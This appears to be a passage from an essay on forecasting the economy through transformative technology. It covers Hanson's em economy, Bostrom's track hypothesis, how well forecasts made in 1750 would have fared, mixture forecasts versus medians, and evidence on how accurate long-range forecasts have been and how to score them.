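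Factories could make workers as quickly as they make other equipment, so the economy would also grow much faster. Hanson estimates a doubling time of a few weeks, partly from how long factories take to produce their own mass in goods and partly from his growth modes. At one doubling a month, the economy would be 17 million times as large after two years. He also predicts that most ems will work about 12 hours of each day they experience, and that most will be temporary copies that end after a short task. Ordinary humans could no longer earn wages, but those who owned assets would get rich quickly. Most readers want to know what happens to humans, but Hanson admits this is harder to predict, because humans would be marginal to the em economy.

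Critics have attacked both the reasoning and the premises. The economist Bryan Caplan wrote on Econlib (2016) that he could have suspended his disbelief about the technology if Hanson had reasoned rigorously from it, but that Hanson had not. Bayesian Investor's review *The Age of Em* (2016) objects that "near subsistence" could mean wages 1 per cent above the cost of living or 50 per cent above it. The difference matters to the ems, since an em earning four times its hardware cost, the top of Hanson's range, could spend three-quarters of its income on other things. The same review suggests that slightly modified emulations of bonobos might be superhuman, in which case human-like minds would not control the world.

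Laws could also make the forecast fail, since premise 3 of the competition argument assumes that nobody intervenes. A minimum wage or a limit on copying would keep wages up if every country enforced it. Hanson replies that this would require strong global coordination and extensive surveillance. That may be difficult, but very capable machines might make surveillance much easier for governments than it is today.

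Hanson also assumed that when ems arrived, other kinds of AI would be less than halfway to human ability. This now looks wrong. Nobody has emulated a human brain, while AI systems that are not copies of brains can already find algorithms that computer scientists had failed to find for decades. Because the forecasts about em religion, romance and swearing depended on ems having human personalities, they lose most of their support.

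The wage argument requires only that workers be cheap to copy, as AI software is. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* applies it to AI in general. If companies can add AI workers much faster than factories and machines, each worker has less to work with and wages fall. Better technology could offset this by making labour more productive. Epoch AI expects technological progress to slow eventually, and considers it highly plausible that scarce land and energy will then push human wages below subsistence. Because wages depend on whether technology improves fast enough to offset the growing number of AI workers, this version gives a direction for the long run but no date.

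### Goals and the track hypothesis

Someone who knows what a chess program is trying to achieve can predict that it will beat a weaker player without predicting its moves. Bostrom (1997), in *Attractors and Values*, a post to a mailing list, applied similar reasoning to whole civilisations. His track hypothesis is that civilisations roughly like ours have only one or a few "tracks" ahead of them, courses of development that they are unlikely to leave once they have started. The argument runs:

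1. Advancing technology makes people better at getting what they want, and eventually lets them change what they want.
2. Only a few ultimate goals have the support of many powerful agents.
3. Whatever the starting point, agents with the same ultimate goal will tend to move the world towards the same state.
4. Therefore the world will probably settle into one of a few states.

Bostrom illustrated this with a story he called somewhat ludicrous, in which one of two religions dominates every civilisation like ours. Each religion uses new technology to keep its followers and win converts, and the winner fills the universe with whatever it considers holy. An observer who could not tell which would win could still predict that the universe would end up in one of two conditions. The distant future would be easier to predict than the route to it, just as a logistic curve's ceiling can be easier to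 predict than when the curve will bend.

He suggested several possible goals for our own civilisation, including as much pleasure as possible, the considered wishes of present-day humans, deep spiritual experiences and maximum reproduction. He also listed annihilation, which need not be anybody's goal. In the longer essay that reused the post, Bostrom wrote that he did not endorse any of these particular claims and offered them only to show how one might begin.

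Premise 2 is the weakest. Powerful people today have many different goals, and they often compromise. Two groups could divide the world's resources in any proportion, which leaves a continuous range of outcomes instead of two tracks. Premise 3 is also weak, because a goal does not always determine what the world should look like. Two civilisations that both wanted as much pleasure as possible might disagree about what kind of mind feels the most pleasure.

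A forecaster who cannot tell which goal will prevail can still predict the means, since many goals require the same ones. People who want to build temples, hospitals or computers all need energy and materials, and protection from anyone who would stop them. So a powerful civilisation will probably collect a lot of energy, although one that mainly wanted to be left alone might not.

Forecasts based on goals can also contradict forecasts based on competition. If the powerful can restrain competition, their goals shape the outcome, and wages need not fall to subsistence just because copying is cheap. If they can't, the world ends up with whatever spreads fastest, even if nobody wanted it. Bostrom's list includes reproduction, so Hanson's world is roughly one of the tracks. A forecaster has to judge how well the powerful will be able to coordinate before relying on either kind of forecast.

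### An observer in 1750

Hanson argues that past forecasters foresaw the social effects of disruptive technologies at least dimly. The Industrial Revolution is a good test because it is the most recent change of growth regime. An informed observer in Britain in 1750 knew about coal and the steam engines that pumped water out of mines. The table lists forecasts such an observer could have made about the next 150 years.

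| Basis | Forecast | Result by 1900 |
|---|---|---|
| Limits | No machine will run without a source of power | Correct |
| Limits | Wood, wind, water and muscle will cap production | Wrong, because of coal |
| Competition | Machines that spin cheaply will ruin people who spin by hand | Correct |
| Competition | Population will grow until wages fall back to subsistence | Wrong: British wages rose while population grew about fivefold |
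| Goals | Richer families will buy more clothes, light and travel | Correct |
| Goals | Richer families will have more children | Wrong: British birth rates fell from the 1870s |

The failure on wages matters most here, because Hanson's forecast uses the same model. Malthus published it in 1798, and another post on Econlib calls it a colossal failure for biological humans but says it will finally apply once people can copy minds like software. The model says that wages fall to near subsistence when population can grow faster than output. Britain's population never grew by much more than 1.5 per cent a year, and output eventually grew faster than that. Copying software is not limited to such a rate, so the reason the model failed before does not apply to ems or AI. Owners may not choose to make all those copies, though, and the last row of the table shows that people do not always have as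 many children as they can afford.

Some forecasts from the period did well. In 1751 Benjamin Franklin wrote that the million or so British colonists in North America would double in number every 25 years, because land was plentiful and people could marry young. He expected them to outnumber the people of England within a century. In 1850 the United States had 23 million people and England about 17 million. Immigration helped, but Franklin's forecast held through the Industrial Revolution mainly because the growth he predicted came from cheap land, which did not depend on manufacturing methods in England.

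The observer could not have predicted when the acceleration would come or how large it would be. Nor could they have forecast electric power stations or the amount of carbon dioxide in the air, a gas that the chemist Joseph Black did not identify until a few years later. Even the table overstates what could have been forecast, because its questions are ones we now know to be important. Somebody in 1750 would have had to think of them first, and then choose between the right and wrong forecasts without knowing the result.

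### Several futures in one forecast

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that the world economy will grow by 3 per cent a year for the next 20 years, and a 20 per cent chance that it will grow by 30 per cent a year. Output would end up 1.8 times as large as today in the first case and 190 times as large in the second.

The median, which has half of the probability on each side, is 1.8. The mean is

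0.8 × 1.8 + 0.2 × 190 ≈ 39

so a forecaster who had to give one number could honestly say either that output will nearly double or that it will grow 39-fold. The median describes the slow future and ignores the fast one. The mean describes neither, because in this example output never ends up anywhere near 39 times today's level. Averaging the growth rates first gives 8.4 per cent a year and a fivefold rise, which is no better.

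The two summaries also respond very differently when the forecaster's opinion changes.

| Chance of 30 per cent growth | Median output after 20 years | Mean output after 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.8 | 3.7 |
| 10% | 1.8 | 21 |
| 20% | 1.8 | 39 |
| 40% | 1.8 | 77 |
| 60% | 190 | 115 |

Raising the chance of fast growth from 1 to 40 per cent does not change the median. Two people with the same median forecast can therefore assign very different chances to a break. The mean does change, but it depends heavily on what is assumed about the unlikely case. If fast growth meant 40 per cent a year instead of 30, the mean would be 169.

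A mixture forecast avoids this by giving the probability of each regime together with a separate forecast for each. In general, if regime *i* has probability *pᵢ*, then

P(output below *y*) = Σ *pᵢ* × P(output below *y* in regime *i*)

A realistic mixture would allow a range of outcomes within each regime, starting with a range of dates for the break. If growth stays at 3 per cent a year for ten years and then jumps to 30 per cent, output after 20 years is 19 times today's, compared with 190 times if the jump happens immediately. The mixture should also include some probability of a collapse and of futures that fit none of the regimes.

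A reader who sees only the median forecast can miss the chance that forecasters give to a break from the trend. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026) asked academic economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, highly accurate forecasters and the public about the American economy. The median answer in every group was growth of 2.5 per cent a year, slightly above the usual medium-run forecast of 2 per cent. But the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the results, which has the same title, reports that economists also gave a 14 per cent chance to extremely rapid AI progress. In that case they expected much faster growth, more inequality in wealth and a large fall in the share of people working or looking for work.

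The answers about rapid progress are conditional forecasts, or predictions of what will happen if a condition is met. People can agree on a conditional forecast while disagreeing about whether the condition will come true. It can also help them choose a policy before anyone knows whether progress will be rapid. For example, the economists predicted that job retraining would add about 2.76 million people to the labour force if it were. But the condition has to be specific. "If AI becomes very powerful" is too vague, because it covers both a world in which everyone owns a share of the machines and one in which a single company owns them all.

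Scenarios make conditions specific by telling a detailed story. *The Age of Em* is a scenario, and Hanson chose some of its assumptions because they were simple to analyse, not because they were the most likely. Scenarios are useful for finding consequences that nobody had thought of, but they are a poor way to express a probability, because each added detail makes the story more vivid and less likely. If a scenario contains 20 independent details that are each 90 per cent likely, the chance that all of them come true is about 12 per cent.

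Exact probabilities matter less for decisions that make sense in more than one regime. Hanson advises people to hold assets that do not depend on wages. A worker who follows this advice gives up little if growth stays at 3 per cent, and would need those assets badly if machines made labour cheap.

### How accurate long-range forecasts have been

Little good evidence exists on the accuracy of forecasts made ten or more years ahead. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* found it hard to learn much from studies of past forecasts. Many forecasts were too vague to check, such as a 1964 prediction that automation would have advanced to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000. A 1980 forecast that the world would have 6.35 billion people in 2000 is easy to check, and was about 3 per cent too high. Even precise forecasts usually lacked probabilities and a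 simple baseline for judging how difficult they had been to make.

*Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) used better data. In 1988 and 1997, the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked specialists and other well-informed people for the probability that certain countries would openly acquire nuclear weapons within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he also asked about border changes over the same periods. All of these forecasts had come due by 2022.

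The researchers used the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability given and what happened, where an event counts as 1 and a non-event as 0. Someone who gives an event a 90 per cent chance scores 0.01 if it happens and 0.81 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. On nuclear weapons, the specialists averaged 0.034 and the others 0.057. At 10 and 25 years, the specialists also clearly beat both a rule that always predicted no change and a rule that used the true frequency of change, which nobody could have known in advance. On borders, the specialists had no advantage, averaging 0.097 against the others' 0.092. Errors grew with the time horizon for both subjects, but 2.5 times as fast for borders.

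So some 25-year forecasts do contain information. But the study was small, with 13 forecasters in 1988, four of them specialists in nuclear weapons, and 34 in 1997, eleven of them specialists. Tetlock and colleagues also chose slow-moving subjects to give the forecasters a reasonable chance of success. The specialists' advantage on nuclear weapons was fragile too, because a single use of the weapons in war before 2022 would have removed it.

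A break can leave even a careful forecasting exercise without questions about important outcomes. The 1988 question list did not include Ukraine or Kazakhstan, which were still parts of the Soviet Union. Three years later both were independent countries with Soviet nuclear weapons on their soil, and forecasters could not be scored on this because the list had no question about it.

Forecasters have also struggled with AI over much shorter periods. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers forecasts that 169 people made in 2022 on 38 questions that had come due by mid-2025. Superforecasters, who have proven records of accuracy, did about as well overall as subject experts. But both groups underestimated AI progress, and according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters underestimated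 it more. A good record on ordinary questions is therefore weaker evidence of accuracy on a subject that is changing unusually fast.

### Scoring a forecast beyond a transition

Forecasts beyond a transition are even harder to score, because there may be only one transition, and a single outcome is weak evidence of who forecasts better. Suppose Ann gives a 20 per cent chance to fast growth within 20 years and Ben gives 5 per cent. If 20 years pass without it, Ben had given that result a 95 per cent chance and Ann 80 per cent, so someone who trusted them equally at the start should now favour Ben by odds of only about 1.2 to 1. If fast growth does come, the odds favour Ann by 4 to 1.

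Conditional forecasts are also hard to check, because the condition may never come true. If Ann is right that fast growth has a 20 per cent chance of happening, there is an 80 per cent chance that nobody will ever be able to check what she said about wages under it. If fast growth does happen, the agency that published the wage figures may have stopped publishing them, or "wage" may mean something different if most workers are software.

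A forecaster can reduce these problems by choosing quantities that would still make sense, such as energy use, naming the source that will settle the question, and saying what happens if that source disappears. Ann could also forecast earlier steps. If she thinks that 30 per cent growth would first require electricity generation to grow by at least 10 per cent a year, she can give a probability for that by 2030, and other people can check it long before the 20 years are over. Her record on such questions would show whether she understands how the transition starts, though she could be right about the electricity and wrong about the wages.
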